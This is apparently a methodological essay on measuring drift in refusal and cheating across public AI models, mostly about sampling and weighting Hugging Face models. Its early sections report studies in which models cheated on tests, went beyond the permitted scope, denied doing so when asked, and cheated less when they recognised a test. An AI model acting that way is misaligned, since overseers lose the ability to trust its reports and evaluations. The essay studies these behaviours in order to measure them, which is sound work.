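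Whether a behaviour counts as cheating can depend on the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its "ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. The first test may have measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase as much as its willingness to break a rule, but its failure to disclose the engine is still troubling.

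The UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and defined cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. A survey should report cheating and denial separately, because denying a violation is closer to deception than the violation itself, and a population could cheat less but become less honest about the cheating that remained.

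### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

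Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $a$ its cheating rate when it does, and $u$ its rate when it doesn't. The surveyor observes

$$ra + (1-r)u,$$

although the rate in ordinary use may be close to $u$. If $u$ is 34% and $a$ is 7%, a model that never recognises the test scores 34%, and one that recognises it half the time scores 20.5%. If newer models in the population recognise tests more often, the survey will show cheating falling even if nothing has changed for users.

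Private test items stop models from memorising answers, but models can still recognise that a situation is artificial. Some of the low rates on Gray Swan's tracker could therefore come from models recognising the test, though there is no direct evidence of this. The comparison between two models can also vary with the test. On Gray Swan's test, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. On a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

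Surveyors can estimate the distortion by running each task with and without a line telling the model it is being tested. A large difference in results is a warning sign, but a small one is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised the test without being told. Surveyors can also use ordinary tasks that happen to have exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 cheated on one such task when peralice tried it.

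### Capability tests that become too easy

A capability test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further progress. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed almost all of it. Pass rates can also overstate ability when models cheat. In Kouremetis's audit, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating.

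Surveyors eventually have to replace a saturated test with a harder one. If average scores then drop from 95% to 40%, the models haven't become less capable, but the surveyor can no longer read progress from the raw scores. The usual solution, which educational testing has used for decades, is to link the tests through shared questions. A simple version assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

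$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

Suppose last year's models took the old test, this year's models took the new one, and twenty questions appeared in both. Each analysis sets zero at the average ability of its own models, so the two scales have different zero points. The shared questions haven't changed, so if their average difficulty was 0.5 last year and appears to be −0.5 this year, this year's models are one unit abler on average. Adding one to the abilities of this year's models puts both groups on the same scale. On that scale, a one-unit gain in ability raises a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to 73%.

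The shared questions must be moderately difficult for both groups, because a question that every model answers correctly gives almost no information about ability. They must also stay secret, because if developers train on them, the questions will look easier and the surveyor will overestimate progress. Developers may have trained on a question if its apparent difficulty falls much more than that of the others.

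Running the same unchanged model checkpoints on an old and a new test can show how the two sets of scores correspond. Such checkpoints can also reveal when a new judge has shifted scores. A fixed set of checkpoints kept for these checks is called a reference panel. RefusalBench's versioning policy provides for "bridge snapshots" when a major new version breaks comparability with the old one, but few other safety tests seem to have a similar provision.

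### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Most of these studies rely on automated judges, which make mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same responses. Across models, the refusal rates for harmless prompts were almost perfectly correlated between the two sets of labels (0.990), but the rates of harmful compliance were much less correlated (0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The labels differed most on answers that combined help with warnings or partial disclaimers.

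If the judge's error rates are known, a surveyor can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not being refusals. The observed refusal rate includes the refusals that the judge catches and the other answers that it mislabels:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

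Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 20% corrects to $0.10 / 0.85$, or about 12%. Nearly nine of the twenty percentage points were false positives. These errors also shrink measured changes over time, so a real ten-point fall would appear as 8.5 points.

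Measuring low cheating rates requires a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would produce a cheating rate of 1% for a model that never cheated, which is higher than Astra's 0.8%. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases, but they are lower bounds only if there are fewer false positives than missed cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the problem by planting detectable shortcuts in coding tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one, though this method may miss shortcuts nobody planted.

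To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of answers by hand, and the sample's size limits the precision of the correction. If a specificity of 0.90 comes from 100 answers that weren't refusals, its standard error is three percentage points. Changing the specificity by that much in either direction moves the corrected rate from 12% to 8.5% or 15%. The surveyor also has to repeat the labeling if the judge changes, and should check different kinds of model separately. If newer models give more of the mixed answers that judges misclassify, using a single correction for the whole population could create a false trend.

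## Choosing which models to sample

Accurate scores can still mislead if they come from the wrong models. A surveyor must first define the target population, the set of models the results should describe. This could be every language model that anyone could download from Hugging Face on 1 December 2026. The surveyor then needs a sampling frame, which is the list to sample from, and a unit, which is what counts as one entry on that list.

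The hub's records can serve as a sampling frame. Laufer and colleagues built theirs by paging through the hub's model lists, which return at most 1,000 entries at a time. Among other quirks, every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 is listed as created on that date, so the records don't show which of those models came first.

### What counts as one model

The repository is the simplest unit to sample because that is what the hub lists, but many repositories contain little that is new. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models in less space, found that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. More than 500,000 repositories, roughly a third, contained at least one redundant file, often because users had re-uploaded files without modifying them. If a hundred people re-upload the same model that often refuses requests, the average refusal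 rate per repository rises even though no new model has become available.

Counting distinct sets of parameters avoids this. A program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, and identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so every compressed copy counts as a new model. That may be right for a survey of behaviour, since compression can affect what a model refuses, but it gives popular models a lot of influence on the results. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report, reports 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. The Qwen team published only 54 of them.

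One compromise is to group each model with its compressed copies, sample the groups, and test one randomly chosen version from each sampled group. Finding the copies takes some guesswork because the hub has no single label for quantized models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

A merge of two models is one set of parameters, so it counts once in a population average. Which lineage to count it in is a problem only when the surveyor reports results by lineage and the parent models come from different lineages. Counting it as half a model in each lineage keeps the totals correct. An adapter can't run without its base model, so the two together count as one model.

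A served endpoint is a different sampling unit from a model file, because two companies can serve the same parameters and get different behaviour. The surveyor should record the provider, model name and date for each endpoint, and keep endpoints and files in separate sampling frames.

### Three million models, most of them hardly downloaded

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million by August, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. About 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, gives the same figures. Hugging Face published the autumn edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. By then the hub had more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's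 *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

The summer figures are hard to reconcile with those from March, when Hugging Face (2026) wrote that only about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. The hub had about two million models in the period the March figures cover. Even if every model added since had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 66%. The two reports probably count models or downloads differently, so a surveyor should recompute the skew in downloads from the sampling frame.

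Many of the popular models are also irrelevant to a survey of refusal. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports, but it is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and cannot refuse anything. The surveyor has to filter the frame by type of model, and the records don't always make this possible. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) could extract a valid base model type for only 103,092 of 239,422 models.

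Automated uploads may make repository counts less meaningful. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face excludes bulk uploads by a few accounts when it counts new scientific datasets, and a surveyor could do the same for models.

### Models missing from the list

The hub doesn't include private models or models available only through an API. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face cautions that its data don't cover API use or private deployments. A survey of the hub therefore can't support a claim about AI models in general. The surveyor would also need a list of API models, compiled from providers' catalogues, and private models would still be missing.

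Some models are published on hubs other than Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists fifteen hubs. In July 2024, Hugging Face had 752,269 models, Spark NLP 41,346, Kaggle 5,932 and the Chinese hub ModelScope 5,749. Those counts are more than two years old, and the smaller hubs may since have caught up somewhat. A surveyor who adds a second hub has to match files between the two, or models published on both will be counted twice.

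The hub's list of models changes even while someone is copying it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) copied 63,182 repositories from the hub over two days in August 2022. Another 186 copies failed, probably because developers had renamed the repositories in the meantime. That is only 0.3%, but losses over a year could be much larger, and models that disappear may differ from those that stay.

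A model with missing lineage records stays in the sampling frame, but it is hard to say which lineage it belongs to. In its March report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags. Researchers can sometimes infer a missing parent from a model's behaviour. Dropping models with incomplete records is risky. If people who remove a model's refusals are less likely to record which model they started from, the remaining sample will make derivatives look safer than they are.

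### Models that will not run

Some models in a sample will not produce answers. If nobody can run a model, perhaps because its repository is empty or its files are corrupt, it doesn't belong in the population and the surveyor can drop it. If other people can run it but the surveyor lacks the hardware or the developer's permission, it counts as what survey statisticians call non-response, like a person who doesn't answer a questionnaire.

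Suppose the surveyor draws 200 little-used models and gets answers from 140, which refuse 40% of harmful requests on average. The true average for all 200 could be anywhere from 28%, if the other 60 would refuse nothing, to 58%, if they would refuse everything. The usual remedy is to group the models, for instance by size and format, and give extra weight to those that ran so that they also represent the models in their group that didn't. This works only if, within each group, the models that ran behave like those that didn't.

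Cost is a likely reason for leaving models out, since the largest, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, have trillions of parameters. A surveyor can test a random quarter of the very large models in the sample and count each one four times, instead of excluding them all.

### Models chosen by hand or by rank

A random sample supports conclusions about models nobody tested, but samples chosen in other ways generally don't, even when they are large. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) listed 555,755 repositories on Hugging Face and analysed the 4,023 most downloaded. It reported a 98% confidence level and a 2% margin of error for this sample, but those figures would be valid only if the researchers had drawn the repositories at random. The study offers no direct evidence about the other 551,732 repositories.

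In a purposive sample, researchers choose cases that suit their question. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) studied how fine-tuning affects the safety of public models and whether a small patch could repair the damage. Han and Takahashi started with a census of text-generation models with one to two billion parameters and picked four base models with many derivatives. A keyword filter cut the tagged derivatives of these four from about 2,700 to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each derivative's README described its task, training method, dataset and safety. Han and Takahashi reviewed the best-documented ones by hand, chose a varied selection, and finally kept 14 models from two lineages.

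They acknowledge that their sample is biased towards well-documented models and is not uniformly random. They also deliberately included models that somebody had made unsafe. This is reasonable for testing a patch, but it makes the averages depend heavily on which models they picked. In the Llama lineage, eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned model. One of the eight was the raw base model, which is the parent of the instruction-tuned model rather than a derivative of it. Leaving it out reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points, and also leaving out one fine-tune, Aegis-SFT-DPO, reduces it to 1.25. The average from a random sample would still vary, but the surveyor could estimate by how much.

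### Drawing a sample of 1,000

Suppose the cleaned frame contains one million distinct language models and downloads are as concentrated as they are across the whole hub. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 856 models that almost nobody has downloaded and only about 15 from the most downloaded 1.5%.

A stratified sample avoids this. The surveyor divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the head is the most-downloaded 1.5%, the tail is everything with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and the middle is the rest. The surveyor decides how many models to draw from each stratum, say 500, 300 and 200. Each model's chance of being sampled, called its inclusion probability, $\pi$, is the number drawn from its stratum divided by the stratum's size.

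| Stratum | Models in frame | Expected in a simple random sample | Drawn in the stratified sample | Inclusion probability | Survey weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 15,000 | 15 | 500 | 1 in 30 | 30 |
| Middle | 129,000 | 129 | 300 | 1 in 430 | 430 |
| Tail | 856,000 | 856 | 200 | 1 in 4,280 | 4,280 |

The survey weight is $1/\pi$, the number of models in the frame that each sampled model represents. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses these weights to undo the uneven sampling. If $y_i$ is the refusal rate of model $i$, $s$ is the sample and $N$ is the number of models in the frame, the estimated average is

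$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the sampled models refuse 80% of harmful requests on average in the head, 60% in the middle and 40% in the tail. The estimate is

$$\frac{500 \times 30 \times 80\% + 300 \times 430 \times 60\% + 200 \times 4{,}280 \times 40\%}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 43\%.$$

A plain average of the 1,000 scores would be 66%, because half the sample comes from the head. The 43% estimate counts each model on the hub once. An estimate for the models people use would also have to weight each model by how much it is used, which download counts indicate only roughly.

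The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased even if the surveyor chooses the strata badly, as long as every model in the frame has a known inclusion probability above zero. Han and Takahashi's selection doesn't meet this condition, because a derivative with an empty README had almost no chance of being selected and the other models' chances are unknown.

The better design depends on the target population. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points within each stratum, the standard error for the head is about 1.3 points with the stratified sample and 7.7 with the simple random one. But for the average over all million models, the stratified sample has a larger standard error, 1.8 points compared with 1.0, because the tail makes up most of the frame but only 200 of the models tested.

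According to Hugging Face's March report, the 200 most-downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A 1-in-30 draw would miss nearly all of these models, so the surveyor can instead include all 200, each with a survey weight of 1, and draw the other 300 head models from the remaining 14,800. The surveyor can also correct for duplicates that the cleaning missed. If a sampled tail model turns out to be in three repositories, it had about three chances of selection, so its survey weight should be about 1,427 instead of 4,280.

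Lifetime downloads are also a poor basis for strata when new models matter. 华尔街见闻 reports that 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. A model released last week starts in the tail even if it is spreading quickly. Recent downloads would work better. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) includes a public dataset of weekly downloads for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, which a surveyor could use to test different cut-offs.

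### Fresh samples or the same models again

To detect drift, the surveyor has to repeat the survey, either with a fresh sample each time or with the same models, known as a panel. Panels usually measure change more precisely, because differences between models cancel out. If each round tests $n$ models, scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's scores in the two rounds, the standard error of the change is

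$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With 500 models and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the change in the mean is 1.9 points for two fresh samples ($\rho = 0$) and 0.6 points for a panel with $\rho = 0.9$.

That precision is of little use for downloadable models, however, because retesting unchanged files mainly reveals changes in the test, and a small reference panel is enough to detect those. A fixed panel also misses every new model, and at least 18% of the models on Hugging Face in August 2026 were not there in January. Fixed panels are more useful for API endpoints, whose behaviour can change under the same name.

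A common compromise is a rotating panel, which national employment surveys use with households. The surveyor keeps part of the sample for the next round and replaces the rest with a new draw from the current frame. Rounds should also be fairly frequent, because engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March report. An annual survey could miss the whole period when a model was popular.

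### Models that disappear

A history reconstructed from today's hub leaves out models that have since been removed. A surveyor would have this problem if, to save money, they sorted the current models by creation date and tested them all now to estimate the average refusal rate a year ago.

Suppose that a hub starts the year with 500 strict models, which refuse 90% of harmful requests, and 500 lenient ones, which refuse 50%. The average is 70%. Over the year the hub removes 200 of the lenient models after complaints, and nobody adds any new ones. The average is now

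$$\frac{500 \times 90\% + 300 \times 50\%}{800} = 75\%.$$

The population's refusal rate has risen by five points, but the reconstruction gives 75% for both dates because it uses only the 800 surviving models. A panel that drops missing models from both rounds has the same survivorship bias. This bias is especially harmful here because selection works partly by removing models.

To avoid it, the surveyor has to save the full sampling frame at every round and treat a removed model as a departure from the population, not as a missing answer. Where licences allow, it also helps to keep the sampled files, so that the surveyor can still test a model with next year's judge after its owner has deleted it.

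## Weighting models by downloads, tokens or users

A survey weight corrects for how the surveyor drew the sample, and a usage weight makes each model count in proportion to how much people use it. The surveyor multiplies the two weights to estimate a usage-weighted average. If the chance of drawing each model was already proportional to its use, the two weights cancel and every sampled score counts equally.

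The same trait can appear to rise or fall depending on how models are weighted. Counting each model once shows what developers have published, weighting by downloads shows what people fetch from a hub, weighting by tokens shows which models produce the most text, and weighting by users shows which models reach the most people.

Suppose a population consists of three models whose behaviour never changes: a small assistant that runs on phones, a large model that companies host, and a hobbyist's fine-tune. The table gives each model's share of downloads, tokens and users in two successive years.

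| | Refuses | Share of downloads | Share of tokens | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small assistant | 90% | 50% → 70% | 30% → 10% | 40% → 45% |
| Large hosted model | 60% | 10% → 10% | 60% → 80% | 50% → 50% |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 30% | 40% → 20% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 5% |
| Population refusal rate | 60% → 60% (equal weights) | 63% → 75% | 66% → 60% | 69% → 72% |

The refusal rate rises by twelve percentage points with download weights, falls by six with token weights and stays the same with equal weights. The token and user figures differ because the large model's customers have started running agents, which generate far more text per user.

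None of these rates measures the share of harmful requests that models refuse in practice, because people with such requests may seek out the fine-tune. If the fine-tune received half of all harmful requests, the large model 45% and the small assistant 5%, the three models would refuse only about 47% of them. Almost nobody outside the companies that serve models could calculate weights based on harmful requests, so surveyors use downloads or tokens as a substitute and should say so.

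### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures downloads by counting every request for certain files in each repository, usually a small configuration file. This includes HEAD requests, which return information about a file without its contents. In GGUF repositories every model file counts, so someone who copies a repository with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads.

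Download counts can also understate use. A program that keeps a local copy of a model may never contact the hub again, and a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. yjernite's *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* attributes further noise to VPNs, cloud machines with changing addresses, and spam downloads that the hub may remove long afterwards. Hugging Face warns researchers that the counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons.

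### Five years of deduplicated downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* is the most thorough study of downloads so far. It uses Hugging Face's complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which counts at most one download per user per model per day, so a server that fetches a model 5,000 times in a day adds one to the count instead of 5,000. The study excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

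Chinese developers' share of downloads seems to depend heavily on how downloads are counted. In the deduplicated data, they had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. The study's public dashboard uses the hub's ordinary counts. From the dashboard, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Chinese models had more than 45% of 2025 downloads of recently released models. That is more than twice the deduplicated share, although the study describes the dashboard's results as "slightly different" in a footnote. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a similar 44.2%, or 2.7 billion downloads. This implies about 6.1 billion downloads for the whole table, nearly three times the deduplicated total for all models over five years. The periods and selections of models differ somewhat, so deduplication may not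 explain all of the difference.

Removing repeated requests from download counts doesn't remove downloads by software that fetches a model every day without using it. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model when its developers test changes to the code. A survey that weights models by downloads could give OPT-125M a lot of influence even though hardly anyone reads its answers.

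To reduce this problem, the researchers use a one-year rolling window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. OPT-125M, for example, gets no weight once it is a year old. They also tried a six-month window and no window at all. In each case, downloads became less concentrated at first and then more concentrated in 2025, but without a window, old models for classifying text and images had far more influence.

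A one-year window on model age makes sense for studying which new models people adopt, but it can create false trait drift. Suppose a lenient model has half of all real use and newer models are stricter. When the lenient model is a year old, it drops out of the calculation and the population's refusal rate jumps, although nobody has switched models. People do use older models. Praas and colleagues report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. A surveyor could publish the rate with and without the window, and exclude models like OPT-125M by name.

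### The 2,875 most popular models

The researchers collected detailed information on the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contains 2,875 distinct models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives the same percentage for the top 200 models alone, probably by mistake. A survey that tested only the top 200 would therefore cover less than half of downloads, perhaps much less.

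Trained annotators recorded each model's size, origin, training methods and documentation. An expert checked about a tenth of the labels and found every field at least 90% accurate. The results are, in effect, a measurement of trait drift for traits that don't require running the models:

| Download-weighted trait in the head sample | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
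| Quantized | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Text embedding or classification model | 75.2% | 28.5% | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Average number of parameters | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

Disclosure may have fallen because people have largely moved from models that classify text to models that generate text or images, and developers may always have disclosed less about the newer kinds. A surveyor could test whether developers have become more secretive by comparing disclosure over time within each kind of model.

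The mean size of downloaded models is also a poor measure of the typical download. It grew about 25-fold between 2023 and 2025 because of a small number of very large models, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million parameters.

### Crediting a derivative's downloads to its base model

When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from another developer's account, the download could count for the copy or for Qwen. For some analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses "recursive model attribution", which traces each derivative through its recorded parents to a model with no known parent and credits that model's developer. If a merge has several parents, the method follows only the first one listed.

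The choice matters a lot for some developers. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22% of downloads of models created in the study's last year. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a machine-written analysis of more recent data, estimates that copies on other accounts received 38% of the Qwen family's downloads in September 2026, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's.

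Crediting a derivative's downloads to its base model helps measure a developer's influence, but it can badly distort a refusal rate. Suppose a base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a derivative refuses 10%, and each has a million downloads. The download-weighted refusal rate is 50%. If the surveyor credits all two million downloads to the base model and uses its score, the rate is 90%. A survey of behaviour should weight each derivative by its own downloads and use its own score. Attribution also depends on whether developers name their base models. If more of them start doing so, those base models will gain share even if nobody changes what they download.

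### What token rankings cover

Token counts come closer to measuring what models write. The best-known public source is OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one API and ranks the models by tokens served.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* considered but did not use OpenRouter's rankings, because the service has a limited selection of models and a limited user base, and its figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. A company that only wants Claude can buy access directly from Anthropic, and none of that traffic reaches OpenRouter. The rankings also miss chatbot apps and models that people run on their own hardware. In July 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, but this ranking covers only OpenRouter's customers and should not be read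 as a ranking of all AI use.

Other companies could fill some of the gaps. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft break down usage by category of model. The web platform Vercel does publish some figures, and 龙 reports that open models handled almost a third of its AI requests in June 2026. But requests are a different unit from downloads, tokens or users, and the number of tokens per request can differ greatly between a one-line question and an agent's hour-long task.

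Token weights also favour models that write or reason at greater length. If one model uses 5,000 tokens to answer a question and another uses 500, the first gets ten times the weight for the same number of questions. To count the answers people receive, a surveyor would have to divide each model's tokens by its average tokens per answer, and would need the provider's data to do so.

### Downloads and tokens in the ATOM report

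*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares downloads and tokens. Its April 2026 snapshot covers about 1,500 prominent open language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes embedding and image models, which makes it more relevant to refusal than a count of everything on the hub.

By March 2026, these models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, including 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family and 476 million of Meta's Llama family. On OpenRouter, by contrast, DeepSeek led the open models in January 2026 with 31.1% of tokens, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%. Meta's share of tokens had fallen from 37.4% to zero in a year.

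People on OpenRouter may still have been using Llama despite that zero, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. A developer whose use is spread over many smaller models can disappear from the data. In February 2026, 11% of new derivatives still used Llama models as their base.

Model size explains much of the difference between the rankings. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters received about three quarters of the downloads in the ATOM data. The skew is even stronger across the whole hub. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion had 1%. Most people cannot run the largest models themselves, so they buy access from a company that may have downloaded the files only once.

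Lambert and Brand conclude that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Their comparison between countries supports this, since Chinese models overtook American ones on both measures. The two measures agree much less when developers are compared, and a survey of refusal needs weights at an even finer level, for individual models.

The Relative Adoption Metric compares a model's downloads with a target for models of similar size at the same time after release. GPT-OSS 120B reached roughly 17–20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. The metric could help researchers look for selection because it separates unusual popularity from the advantages of being small or old. But it still measures only downloads, and DeepSeek was the leading developer by tokens.

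### When the count changes

A weight can change because a company has changed how it counts. Hugging Face openly changed how it counts dataset downloads in September 2024, so a graph that spans that month combines two different measurements. It previously counted how often people loaded a dataset with one Python library. It now counts requests for files and treats one user's requests within five minutes as a single download.

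Other breaks come without warning. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, documents all-time download totals that shrank in June 2026. In five days, the total fell by 8.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.6% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 10.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face staff said they were working on the problem, which they called a known issue, but did not explain its cause.

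The change in counts would barely affect a survey that weighted these three models by all-time downloads, since DeepSeek's share of their total fell only from 17.8% to 17.2%. But weighting by recent use normally means subtracting an earlier total from a later one, which gives a meaningless weight of −1.7 million downloads for Qwen3.5-4B. The surveyor should treat such a drop as a revision, keep the original figures, and mark the period's downloads as unknown.

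If a hub's recorded downloads fell by 30% in a month and every model lost the same proportion, usage shares and the population's download-weighted refusal rate would not change. But if the downloads fell because the hub had stopped counting HEAD requests, models that software checks automatically would lose more than others, and the refusal rate could shift. A change in counting would probably appear as a sudden drop on a single day, with no similar fall in tokens served or new derivatives. Ideally, the hub would publish counts from both the old and new methods for a month so that surveyors could link the two series.

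Researchers can introduce a break in a data series by changing how they filter it. Lambert and Brand removed outliers from their download data up to 10 July 2025, but not from the data they added from August onwards. The Chinese lead over the United States then grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads. Unfiltered spikes may account for some of that growth, though OpenRouter's figures also show a large shift towards Chinese models.

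### When one model has half the weight

Usage weights let a few models dominate the result. Kish's effective sample size, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted observations that would provide about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a survey tests 1,000 models. One of them has half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally. Then

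$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 999 \times (0.5/999)^2} \approx 4.$$

If the scores behave like independent draws with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 15 points instead of one. By the same formula, the stratified sample of 1,000 models had an effective sample size of only about 269, so it gave a less precise average for the whole frame than a simple random sample of 1,000 would have.

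Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the scores, and it can be too pessimistic when the surveyor makes sure to test every dominant model. If the model with half the weight is certain to be in the survey, its score is known apart from testing error, and only the other half of the average depends on which models were sampled. The low effective number still shows how exposed the population is to chance drift. If a rival that refuses 40 percentage points less often replaced the dominant model for reasons unrelated to refusal, the population's refusal rate would fall by 20 points.

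Economists measure the same kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. When the shares add up to one, Kish's effective number is one divided by this index. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the indices for developers and countries started between about 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021, equivalent to two or three equal competitors. Downloads were much less concentrated among individual models in the study's last year. No model had more than 2.8% of the downloads of newly created models, so the effective number was at least 36. On OpenRouter, the shares of DeepSeek and Xiaomi alone imply an effective number of no more than six open-model developers in January 2026.

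### Trimming and gaming the weights

Survey researchers often trim extreme weights, which means capping them and spreading the excess over the rest of the sample. In the example of 1,000 models, cutting the dominant model's weight from 50% to 10% raises the effective sample size from 4 to about 92. But if this model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the others average 50%, the weighted refusal rate drops from 70% to 54%. If the model does account for half of all use, the trimmed estimate is more precise but 16 points too low.

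Trimming is easier to justify when the download count is suspect. In *Report*, llama-anon asked whether Hugging Face's counter was broken after one model showed 758 million downloads in a month, about a third of all the deduplicated downloads that *Economies of Open Intelligence* found in five years. A surveyor should investigate such a model before giving it any weight. The surveyor should also set the cap before anyone sees the refusal rates and keep it the same in every round, because a change in trimming could look like trait drift.

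Someone might also inflate a count on purpose, especially if survey results began to affect a developer's reputation or regulation. A script can request a configuration file thousands of times at almost no cost. Counting each user once a day makes this harder, but one person can use many accounts or addresses. Faking token use costs more, unless the provider gives tokens away. Counts of derivatives are vulnerable too. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter, which required more than five downloads. A surge in downloads without a rise in tokens or derivatives is worth investigating, though it could also come from an app that runs the model on people's phones.

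### Separating shifts in use from shifts in behaviour

With reliable weights, a surveyor can split a change in the population's refusal rate, $R$, into two parts. Let $w_i$ be model $i$'s share of use and $y_i$ its refusal rate. If $\Delta$ means the change between two years and a bar means the average of those years, then

$$\Delta R = \sum_i \bar{y}_i\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta y_i.$$

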